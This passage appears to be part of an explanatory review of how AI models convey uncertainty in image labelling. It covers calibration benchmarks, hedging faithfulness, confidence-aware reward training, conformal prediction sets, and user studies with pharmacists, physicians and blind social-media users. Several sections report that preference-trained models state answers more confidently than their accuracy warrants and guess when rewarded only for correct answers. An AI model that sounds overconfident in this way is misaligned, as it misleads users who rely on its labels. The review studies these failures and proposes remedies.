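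These models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Calibration has improved on some general tests of language models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 0.124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5's error was 0.067. Some cheap models still did badly, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.344.

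Users may get few useful warnings even when average error is low. A newer test of AI agents that answer questions, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), had less encouraging results. GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% on 123 answers but got 83% of them right. In a version that buried the evidence, it stated a confidence below 90% on only five answers, which included four of its 26 errors. Claude Fable 5 separated its answers into more distinct levels of confidence. Neither test measures image labelling, so the figures for images could have improved or worsened since *WorldVQA*.

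### Why assistants hedge too little

In all these tests, the models were asked to state their confidence as a number. Most users don't ask for one, so it matters to them whether the assistant hedges without prompting.

Yona and colleagues measured this with their faithfulness score. To estimate internal confidence, they asked a model the same question 20 more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the original. Another model, Gemini Ultra, judged how decisive the original sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an answer that makes a single claim,

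faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If an assistant answers "This is an otter" and 8 of the 20 new answers name another animal, its internal confidence is 0.60. If the flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is also 0.60. The hedged answer "I would say it's an otter", which Tao and colleagues' raters put at 62%, would have a faithfulness of 0.98.

Yona and colleagues measured how well models' hedging matches their internal confidence. They gave each confidence level equal weight so that a model that never hedges wouldn't score well just because it was confident on easy questions. Such a model scores about 0.5. On two sets of text questions in 2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and without special instructions they didn't hedge at all. With a prompt to hedge when uncertain, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra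 on one of the two sets. The models hedged some answers they were confident about and stated some doubtful ones without hedging.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced part of the problem to preference training. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

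The researchers compared three versions of GPT-3. The original and a version trained on example answers used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, but the version with preference training used more expressions of certainty. Llama 2 models showed the same switch. Scores from a public reward model suggest a reason. On openings such as "I think it's", it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86.

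The human preferences behind that reward model were much milder. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters may also have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse, not because they were hedged. When the researchers asked models to express their certainty, answers that expressed doubt were right only 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. This can't explain the reward model's scores, because the openings it scored contained no answers. Its scores for complete answers might differ less, though, since reward models don't usually score fragments.

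The evidence comes from 2023 models answering text questions, and later work suggests that training after the initial phase has mixed effects. Terranova and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches them to follow requests. After tuning, the models' internal confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones but less well calibrated, while their stated confidence was better calibrated.

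Scoring only by correct answers also encourages models to guess. A common form of reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 20% chance of naming an animal correctly, a guess earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Hedging the guess doesn't change its score. The same is true under *WorldVQA*'s marking instructions, which count "I'm not sure, maybe it's B" as wrong when the answer is A.

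### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One remedy is to make confidence part of the reward. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, build on a 2025 method called RLCR, in which a model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%.

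The squared penalty is lowest on average when a model's stated confidence equals its chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Other methods use a logarithmic penalty. A method called LACIE trains a model as a speaker whose answers a listener judges. Researchers developed most of these methods for text.

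Xiao and colleagues argue that a single score isn't enough for images. A model might call a mink an otter because it misread the picture, or because it saw the animal correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. Their model describes the picture, reasons about it, gives its answer and then states two scores, one for seeing (v) and one for reasoning (r). The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

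overall confidence = 2vr / (v + r)

With v = 0.3 and r = 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.60. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower score, which makes sense when sound reasoning can't correct for a misread image.

The overall confidence earns a reward for matching the correctness of the answer, as in RLCR. The seeing score needs its own target, but the training data doesn't say whether the model's description of each picture was right. The researchers estimate this from the model's behaviour:

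1. They mask 80% of the picture and measure how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description change. A small change suggests that the model was guessing from the question.
2. They measure how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. An even spread suggests that it was torn between descriptions.
3. They combine the measurements into a number between 0 and 1, which is high when the description depends on the picture and the model is sure of its words.
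4. The model loses reward in proportion to the squared gap between that number and its seeing score.

When an answer is bad, training penalises the most visually uncertain words slightly more. The estimate of visual uncertainty is only moderately reliable, with an AUROC of 0.746 against Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts on 1,500 image descriptions.

The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 visual reasoning problems, then tested it on 13 benchmarks:

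| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one score | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR, two scores | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two scores brought no improvement by itself. The further improvement came from giving the seeing score its own target and from the extra penalty. Much of the overall drop in calibration error probably came from better answers. Accuracy rose by 21 points, which would account for about two thirds of the drop if the model had kept stating the same confidence. The rise in AUROC is harder to attribute to better answers, and it means the trained model's low scores identify its errors better.

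The improvement may be smaller for everyday photos, since most of the benchmarks are mathematical. On A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about photos, the original model already had a calibration error of only 0.022, and training lowered it slightly, to 0.017. Its AUROC rose from 0.584 to 0.695, meaning its confidence scores became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning

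Even if a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, that match may not show how the model arrives at its confidence. To test this, Yang and colleagues looked at the models' own hesitations and also changed what the models had written before stating a score. They replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with a different version and measured how much the probabilities of the possible confidence scores changed.

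In the original Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the answer left the probabilities almost unchanged in 58–72% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After VL-Calibration training, this rose to 78–89%. Replacing the description had almost no effect in about 40% of cases before training and 82–90% after.

A model's confidence fell slightly as the researchers hid up to three quarters of its written reasoning, but rose when they hid all of it. The VL-Calibration model was on average 1.2 points more confident without its reasoning than with it. In another test, the researchers planted a single error in an otherwise correct description, line of reasoning or answer. The VL-Calibration model was only 5.3 points more confident in the correct versions than in the flawed ones, and the original model was 5.9 points more confident.

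Despite these results, the scores may still depend on the picture. When Yang and colleagues hid the written reasoning, the model could still use the question and the image, and a blurry photo might lower its confidence directly. Xiao and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect. On one set of maths problems, their trained model's average confidence was 83% with the image and 22% without it. The original model still reported 70% without the image.

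The model's stated confidence hardly changes when its answer does, which is a more serious problem for image labelling. If a model would state 80% for the same photo whether it had written "otter" or "mink", the 80% reflects how hard the photo is and is little help in judging that particular label. Users could still benefit, because hard photos produce more wrong labels. But they would get no warning of the model's mistakes on easy photos, which they are least likely to check. These models, too, were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so larger assistants may do better.

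### Turning a number into a phrase

Even with a decent confidence score, an assistant still has to put it into words. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this with a lexicon of hedges. They collected hedges from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, had another model write each hedge into a range of statements, and asked a panel of AI models to rate how confident the statements sounded. The lexicon records each hedge's average rating and how much its ratings varied.

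Their method then processes an answer in several steps. For example, if an assistant answers the same question 20 times and says "otter" 12 times, its raw confidence is 60%. The method corrects this number using the model's record on questions with known answers. If answers at 60% have been right only half the time, the corrected confidence might be 50%. This correction, called Platt scaling, is closely related to temperature scaling but can also shift all the scores up or down.

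The method then selects hedges with an average rating near 50% and a similar spread of ratings. A language model rewrites the answer using one of these hedges, for example as "It might be an otter." The method can also start from other measures of confidence, such as token probabilities, instead of repeated answers.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on five open models and three sets of text questions. Calibration improved by up to 58% and faithfulness by up to 66%. Their faithfulness measure is based on how surprised readers would be to learn whether the answer was right, and it penalises a wrong answer most when its wording sounds confident to nearly everyone. A wrong answer that the model has high confidence in can therefore be faithful by Yona and colleagues' definition but not by this one.

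Models may lose little accuracy by expressing confidence in words instead of numbers. Terranova and colleagues tested models on multiple-choice text questions and used native speakers' ratings to convert the models' hedges into probabilities. These were better calibrated than the percentages the models stated. Token probabilities did best, followed by estimates based on repeated answers.

Yeh and colleagues' lexicon relies on AI raters, so a phrase the method selects for 50% confidence could sound stronger or weaker to people. A developer could use human ratings instead, but they would make little difference for dark photos like Ferdous's, because the confidence score stays high even when the label is wrong, and the method would still choose a confident phrase.

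## Experiments that show scores or several candidate labels

A model's confidence predicts its errors imperfectly, but seeing it might still help users label pictures more accurately. Researchers test this by having people label pictures with a model's advice and varying how much of the model's uncertainty they show. In the experiments below, the uncertainty appears as a number, a colour, a chart or a list of candidate labels, without hedging words. Most of the advice came from classifiers far weaker than today's assistants.

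### Shaded labels from good and bad classifiers

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 online workers to name the object in noisy photos, choosing from 16 labels such as bear, boat and oven. For each of 192 photos, participants first chose a label on their own, then saw a classifier's advice and gave a final answer. They then saw the correct label, so they could learn how far to trust the classifier and themselves.

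About half of the participants saw only the classifier's top label, highlighted in a fixed shade of green. The rest saw all 16 labels, shaded from white for no confidence to dark green for very high confidence.

The advice came from three versions of VGG-19, an image network from 2014. The version with no extra training on noisy photos labelled them much less accurately than people did. The version with a little extra training was about as accurate as people, and the version with much more was more accurate than people. Each participant worked with only one version.

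| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of a correct final answer | Effect on the odds of switching from the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as good as people | No significant effect | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these percentages are larger than the corresponding changes in accuracy. If 70% of final answers were correct without the display, a 14% rise in the odds would bring accuracy to about 73%, and a 23% fall would bring it to about 64%.

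With the best classifier, people who saw its confidence changed their answers less often and were right more often than people who did not see it. The researchers suggest that people who were already sure of an answer could see when the classifier was unsure, and so kept their own label instead of deferring to a model they knew to be good. With the worst classifier, people who saw its confidence changed their answers more often and gained less from the advice, although on average they still did better than they had alone.

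The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether its low accuracy or its misleading scores caused the harm. Their results therefore don't establish that a model's accuracy determines whether confidence displays help or harm. Separating the effects of accuracy and calibration takes an experiment that changes calibration directly, as *Learning to Trust* (2026) did with a task about coloured dots.

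The displays also differed in how many labels they contained. If someone first answered "dog" and the classifier favoured "cat", with "bear" as a weaker candidate, the shaded display offered two suggestions to switch to instead of one. Some of the extra switching with the weaker classifiers may therefore come from the additional suggestions more than from doubt. But the additional suggestions can't explain everything, because the same display reduced switching with the best classifier.

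Each combination of classifier and display was tested on only 20 to 24 people. The analysis adjusted for how noisy each photo was, but not for how well each group had done before seeing any advice. A few unusually good labellers in one group could therefore account for part of the 14% improvement (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%).

### Probabilities added to the same list

*Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested 201 people on 32 photos of plants and animals. For each photo, participants first chose from six possible labels in random order. They then saw the same labels ranked by an AI from most to least likely, and chose again. Using the same labels both times avoided the problem of unequal lists.

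About half the participants saw only the ranking. The others also saw the AI's probability for each label and a coloured bar, which was green above 75% and red at 25% or below, with yellow and orange in between. The AI, a 2012 image network called AlexNet, had produced only five labels per photo, so the researchers added a sixth. On the five photos where none of AlexNet's labels was right, the added one was correct.

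| Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before seeing the AI's ranking | 36% |
| People with the ranking only | 52% |
| People with the ranking and probabilities | 57% |
| The AI's top label | 59% |

Trust ratings averaged 3.5 out of 5 in both groups, so showing the AI's doubt did not reduce people's trust in it. People's confidence in their own answers also did not differ significantly between the groups.

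The five-point gain may have come from people using low probabilities to spot weak labels, or from the numbers and bars leading them to pick the top label more often. The data fit the second explanation well. A participant who always picked the top label would have scored 59%, more than either group averaged. Accuracy also varied less among people who saw the probabilities, with a standard deviation of 5 points compared with 9 for those who didn't, as it would if more of them were following the AI.

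To score above 59%, people had to reject the top label on some of the 13 photos where it was wrong and choose the right label instead. The probabilities were of limited help. On the five photos where the researchers had added the right label, that label had a probability below 1% and a red bar, so anyone who relied on the probabilities would have avoided it.

The results on domain knowledge also suggest deference. On a six-point scale, participants rated their ability to identify plants at 2.0 and animals at 3.4. Showing probabilities raised accuracy on plants from 46% to 53%. The rise on animals, from 59% to 63%, was not significant once the researchers accounted for self-rated knowledge. If people had been using the probabilities to decide when to trust their own judgment, they should have gained more on animals, which they knew more about.

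Without probabilities, people who rated their knowledge of animals highly were much surer of their answers than people who didn't. Showing probabilities made the first group less confident and the second more confident, so that the two were about equally sure. That was probably an improvement, since self-rated knowledge was a poor predictor of accuracy.

The study can't show how real experts would react, because nobody who saw the probabilities claimed to know plants well. Participants also rated their own knowledge after the task, so their impression of how it had gone may have influenced their ratings.

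### How a prediction set is built

A ranked list of six or ten labels is the same length however clear the photo is, whereas a prediction set gets longer as the model becomes less certain. Designers build prediction sets with *conformal prediction*, a method that requires a trained classifier and some labelled pictures that weren't used to train it. For example, they might use 99 such pictures to build sets meant to contain the right label 95% of the time.

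1. For each picture, they rank the labels by score and add up the scores from the top down to the true label. If the scores are 0.67 for otter, 0.24 for beaver and 0.09 for mink, the total is 0.67 for a picture of an otter and 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91 for a picture of a beaver.
2. They sort the 99 totals from lowest to highest and take the 95th as the threshold. Let's say it is 0.90.
3. For each new picture, they add labels to the set from the top of the ranking until the total reaches 0.90.

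A clear photo with a score of 0.96 for otter gets a set with one label. The photo with scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gets two labels, otter and beaver. A murky photo with scores of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 for its top four labels gets all four.

The method works because the new picture also has a total, though nobody can compute it without knowing the true label. If the new picture is of the same kind as the other 99, its total is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 95 of those places the total is no higher than the threshold, so the true label is in the set. In symbols, where C(X) is the set for picture X, Y is the true label and α is the error rate that the designer will tolerate (here 0.05),

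P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The scores don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. If a model's scores are inflated, the totals for the 99 pictures are higher too, and so is the threshold. But the 95% is an average over many pictures, and it applies to the set as a whole, not to any one label in it.

Zhang and colleagues used 25,000 photos to find the threshold for a classifier with 1,000 possible labels. Their version of the method penalises unlikely labels to keep the sets short. On another 25,000 photos, more than half of the sets contained at most one label, but 1,179 contained more than 100.

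### Long lists on clear and damaged photos

Zhang and colleagues recruited 600 people to label 16 photos each. Four of the photos were ordinary, and 12 were out-of-distribution images with blur, frost or snow added at the highest severity. The advice came from a wide residual network, an older type of classifier that was right on 82.5% of ordinary photos. A quarter of the participants got no advice, and the rest saw the top label with its score, the top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. All participants could search the full list of 1,000 labels.

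The researchers classed a photo as easy if the classifier gave the true label a score above about 0.49, and as hard if the score was lower. Photos classed as hard were therefore difficult for the model, but not always for people.

On the easy damaged photos, the classifier's top label was always right, so people could get every photo right by accepting it. Those who saw only that label got 89.6% right. Accuracy was 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with prediction sets, where the extra labels gave people more chances to go wrong.

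The hard damaged photos fell into two groups, one with smaller prediction sets (30 labels on average) and one with larger sets (91 on average).

| Advice | Smaller sets: advice included the right label | Smaller sets: people's accuracy | Larger sets: advice included the right label | Larger sets: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label with score | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
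| Top ten with scores | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

On the photos with smaller prediction sets, the top label was always wrong. People who saw it were less accurate than people who saw no predictions, even with a score beside the label, although the margins of error overlap slightly. People who saw prediction sets were nearly twice as accurate as people without help, because the sets usually contained the right label and some people recognised it. People chose the right label only about half as often as it appeared in the sets.

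On the photos with larger prediction sets, people with no advice did as well as people shown the sets, and much better than people shown either of the other displays. People shown ten labels with scores did 22 points worse than people with no advice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system might do better to withhold its predictions for these photos. A set of 91 labels could then be an internal signal that the user should look at the photo without help.

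Oddly, unaided people were more than twice as accurate on the photos the model was most uncertain about. This may reflect a real difference between human and machine vision, or it may be due to the choice of pictures. Each group had only ten photos, so a few recognisable objects could have raised the average.

On hard photos without damage, people were more accurate with shorter sets of labels. They got 74.2% right when the sets averaged 8 labels, compared with 64.5% with the top ten labels and 55.6% with the top label alone. When the sets averaged about 50 labels, they got 52.8% right.

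Long lists also seem to have discouraged people from looking further. About 60% of those who saw a single label explored the tree of possible labels for a better match, compared with 23–28% of those who saw longer lists. When people mislabelled an ordinary photo, the right label had been among those shown 60% of the time for people who saw prediction sets and 80% of the time for people who saw ten labels.

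Averaged over all the photos, accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the sets. The small advantage for sets depends on the mix of photos. The researchers chose as many hard photos as easy ones, and three damaged photos for every ordinary one. In everyday use, with mostly clear pictures and a much better model, a single label would probably give the highest accuracy.

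Participants didn't notice which display helped them most. When the researchers asked how much they would pay to use the same display again, the averages were $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for the sets. Each display had raised earnings by less than a dollar, and the sets had raised them the most.

The experiment can't separate the effect of a list's length from the effect of the scores, because the sets had no scores and the other displays did. It also had no group that saw a label without any sign of doubt, so it can't compare showing doubt with giving a flat answer.

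*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison, a preregistered randomized trial in which some people received conformal sets and others received sets of a fixed size. People with the conformal sets were more accurate. Because both kinds of set were built to contain the right answer equally often, the advantage must have come from the size of the conformal sets, which varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers compare a long set to a person who is unsure and offers alternatives.

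### When to go outside the set

According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the best way for a person to use a prediction set is underdefined. The accept-or-check rule needs the probability that a particular label is right, which a prediction set does not give. A set containing otter and beaver could come from scores of 0.67 and 0.24 or from scores of 0.48 and 0.47, and a user might reasonably accept "otter" in the first case and look it up in the second.

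A user who thinks the animal is a mink, which isn't in the set, has a harder choice. The set misses the right label only about 5% of the time on ordinary pictures, so the user should override it only when unusually sure. People may not be good at judging this. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) therefore describes a system that makes users choose from the set, and cites a large experiment to support this. People in that experiment who were free to go outside the set sometimes found a right label that it had missed, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the right label was in the set.

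That comparison is slightly biased against free choice, because some of those wrong answers may have come from inside the set, where the restriction wouldn't have prevented them. The restriction also depends on the guarantee, which fails on unfamiliar pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that sets for damaged photos generally contained the right label only about 80% of the time, so a user who had to choose from the set would get the other 20% wrong.

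### Colours that mark doubtful boxes

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 120 people correct the boxes that a model had drawn around objects in driving photos. Half saw plain boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured from blue, where the model's uncertainty about the edge's position was low, to red, where it was high. The colours did not show uncertainty about what the object was, such as a cyclist or a tram.

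The researchers scored each box by its overlap with a box carefully drawn by a person, as a percentage of the total area covered by the two boxes. The model alone scored 86.9%, people with plain boxes 88.3% and people with coloured boxes 89.0%. The colours also cut the average time per photo from 26.7 to 24.8 seconds.

These gains are modest, and the improvement in quality was not significant across all photos once the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the model's boxes. It was still significant for the medium and difficult photos. On easy photos, where there was little to fix, the colours made no clear difference.

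The edits are stronger evidence that the colours worked. People with plain boxes were more likely to adjust high-confidence boxes, which were mostly fine, than low-confidence ones. With colours, the pattern reversed, and people left more of the good boxes alone and changed more of the low-confidence ones. A well-placed hedge on a label should shift attention in the same way.

These participants did better than the model alone, unlike the people who named plants and animals with AlexNet's help. Correcting a bad box is easy once the colour has drawn attention to it, because anyone can see whether a box fits a car, while telling an otter from a mink takes more knowledge.

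### Clinicians and medical images

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) studied how pharmacists check whether the pills in a bottle match the prescription. Thirty pharmacists compared photos of filled bottles with reference photos, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. With AI help, half the pharmacists saw check marks showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched, and the other half also saw a histogram of the model's probabilities.

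The model was an image network that normally identified pills with 98.5% accuracy. The researchers chose pictures that it identified much less accurately, so that pharmacists would see enough errors. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each situation.

| Situation | Trials with AI | No AI | Plain advice | Advice with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
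| Right drug, AI accepts it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI accepts it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All trials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The histogram helped pharmacists resist bad advice, but it also led them to reject more of the drugs that both they and the AI should have accepted. Those were the most common cases, so overall accuracy was slightly lower with the histogram than with plain advice.

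Overall accuracy gives the same weight to needless rejections and missed wrong drugs, though they aren't equally bad. Per 100 bottles, the histogram led to about 2.3 more needless rejections than plain advice and about 1.1 fewer missed wrong drugs. By the cost-loss rule, the histogram was worth having if missing a wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one, which is surely true in a pharmacy.

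However, the experiment made wrong drugs far more common than they are in practice. Suppose only 1.5% of bottles contained the wrong drug, the AI's advice was right 98.5% of the time, and pharmacists reacted as they did here. The histogram would then cause about 75 needless rejections for each additional wrong drug it caught. That could still be worthwhile, but it would add a lot of work, and pharmacists might start to ignore the display.

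Lester and colleagues think the histogram introduced doubt and made pharmacists more cautious. This explanation fits three of the four situations, but not the one in which the AI wrongly rejected the right drug. In that situation, pharmacists with the histogram rejected the drug less often than those with plain advice. They may have doubted the AI's advice whether it was to accept or reject a drug, and not just been more cautious.

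With 15 pharmacists in each group, the figures are rough. The researchers emphasise the protection against accepting a wrong drug on the AI's advice, but this was measured on two bottles per pharmacist. The rates of 83.3% and 76.7% are 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

Pharmacists with the histogram also decided faster and trusted the AI more. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) had similar results with nine physicians who reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see where the model was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Showing a model's uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily reduce trust, at least among professionals. However, higher trust and faster reviews are improvements only if the physicians still catch the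 bad outlines.

Evidence from language models is more recent but harder to interpret. In a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with a model's suggestions. GPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right on 76% of cases, while the older GPT-4o, working from the images, was right on 27%. Readers made better use of the advice when the model's confidence was higher. This correlation doesn't show that displaying confidence helps, because confident suggestions may have been right more often or come with easier cases.

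The written reasons given with the suggestions also influenced readers. Better-argued reasons made readers less likely to reject right suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. When the model misdiagnosed a chest tumour as a synovial sarcoma and gave a persuasive explanation, four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

### From scores to sentences

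Scores and lists of candidate labels are practical for researchers, who can take the model's uncertainty directly from its output, show it in the same format with every picture, and count how often people accept right and wrong labels at each level of confidence. These experiments can establish whether people respond to differences in confidence and whether their answers improve, but not how they would respond to a hedged sentence such as "I'm not sure, but I think this is an otter."

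Much of the benefit of a list of labels may come from the alternatives it offers rather than the uncertainty it conveys. Someone who sees "otter, beaver, mink" might recognise the animal as a mink. If a hedged answer names only the otter, a user who takes the hedge seriously still has to think of the mink on their own.

Scores appear beside every label, whereas hedges appear on only some answers. A high score can reassure users as much as a low one warns them. With a hedge, users have to guess the probability. A hedge also sounds like a speaker admitting ignorance, which may affect trust in a way that a score shown as an orange bar doesn't.

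None of the experiments above gave one group a score and another group a phrase expressing the same confidence. An experiment with blind users has made that comparison for image captions. Words and numbers share at least one weakness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study of 210 people judging moves in a visual puzzle, in which worded hedges helped only when they fell on the wrong moves. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers need to keep the picture, the label and the accuracy of the advice the same and change only the sentence.

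## Experiments on worded doubt about images

Blind people can't compare an image-describing tool's answer with the picture, so how the tool expresses doubt matters more to them than to most people. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) report the experiment that comes closest to a direct test of hedged image labels. They showed blind participants the same pictures and captions and varied only the wording about confidence. Before the experiment, they met with six blind Twitter users to learn what people thought of hedged captions.

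### Explaining away wrong captions

The six participants used a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud. They went through 14 tweets with pictures, most of which Microsoft's image-recognition service had captioned. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important, and four were completely wrong. The service's confidence appeared in phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think it's" and "I'm 98% sure that's". The researchers explained these phrases and warned participants that some captions would be wrong.

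Participants still believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged followers to disprove opponents who might say that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, after the words "I am not really confident, but I think it's". One woman reasoned that the tweet would make sense if the skateboarder was an older man, and said she would probably have shared it. She had also said that she trusted the captions only 50% and normally asks her daughter to check a picture before sharing it.

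In another tweet, the *New York Times* asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. The picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's David, but the caption, again hedged, described a person holding a tennis racquet. One participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay. Another wondered what a racquet had to do with the story and wanted to read the article to find out.

The participants had noticed the hedges, and one joked about another caption, "He THINKS it's a plate of pasta and broccoli?" The man who was curious about the racquet called the confidence levels the least useful information he had heard, since most people would understand that a computer had written the captions. He also said he would understand if the racquet turned out to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball. He seems to have taken the hedge to mean that the object might be something similar, not that the caption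 might be entirely wrong. If other people read hedges this way, someone who hears "I'm not sure, but I think it's an otter" may consider that it could be a beaver, but not that it could be a floating log.

These sessions can't show how much the hedges mattered, because nobody heard the same captions without them. Participants might have believed unhedged captions even more readily. The researchers had also asked them to think aloud, which may have encouraged them to come up with explanations.

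After hearing what the pictures really showed, one man said he still preferred more information, even if it could be wrong, because he could decide whether to trust it. The woman who had believed there was a skateboarder preferred less information that she could rely on. Blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) also had mixed opinions about whether such tools should indicate uncertainty.

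### The chance of being right or of being wrong

For the online experiment, MacLeod and colleagues recruited 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users in the United States. Each person heard ten tweets with computer-generated captions, and a warning that the captions might not be accurate. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four ways of expressing the captioning service's confidence. For a caption with 80% confidence, the openings were:

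| | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "There's an 80% chance …" | "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think …" |
| Words | "I'm really confident …" | "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think …" |

The researchers wanted people to be more sceptical of captions that seemed out of place, such as the one about a skateboarder. They chose four captions that fit their tweets well, four that fit badly and two in between. After each tweet, participants rated how much the caption had improved their understanding of the picture. At the end, they rated their trust in the captions overall and said which pictures they wanted to know more about and why. The researchers used these last answers to give each caption a trust score from 1 to 3.

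| Average rating | Positive framing | Negative framing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that fit badly (1–3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness of captions that fit badly (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Helpfulness of captions that fit well (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

People found the odd captions as helpful as the sensible ones when the framing was positive. When it was negative, they found the odd ones less helpful and trusted them less, while their trust in the sensible ones did not differ significantly. Overall trust averaged 3.9 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the groups. Whether the confidence was in words or numbers also made no significant difference.

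Negative framing seemed to make people more selective without discouraging them from using the tool. MacLeod and colleagues recommend it for that reason, but the evidence for it is weaker than their recommendation implies.

The effects are small, and the statistics probably overstate their certainty. The reported test of trust in badly fitting captions implies about 400 ratings, four from each person, and appears to treat them as independent. But a trusting person is likely to give high ratings throughout. If each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, four of them would provide only as much information as 1.6 independent ratings. The probability of seeing a difference in trust this large by chance would then rise from less than 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 30, and the improvement in the helpfulness of well-fitting captions would no longer be statistically significant. The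 researchers also compared five ratings across several overlapping sets of tweets, which makes a few chance findings more likely.

The positive and negative versions differed in more than framing. Most of the negative ones added the hedge "but I think". In the word conditions, the versions also differed in how much doubt they expressed. For the least certain captions, the positive version was "I'm only sort of confident" and the negative one was "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". Most readers would probably infer a lower probability from the second phrase, so stronger doubt might explain the result just as well as negative framing. The number conditions avoid this problem, except for one pair that gave the skateboarder caption a 23% chance of being right and a 67% chance of being wrong. These don't add up to 100%, so one may be a misprint.

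A more important limitation for image labelling is that a caption can fit its tweet and still be wrong. One tweet was a request for wildlife photos, and its picture of two otters floating on their backs had the caption "a bear is swimming in the water". Another well-fitting caption described broccoli on a plate that held pasta with pesto and basil. Negative framing did not significantly lower trust in the well-fitting captions, and people found them slightly more helpful as a group. The framing seems to have helped only when the tweet already gave people a reason to be suspicious. Someone who asks about a wet brown animal rarely has such a clue, because the wrong answer is usually another plausible animal.

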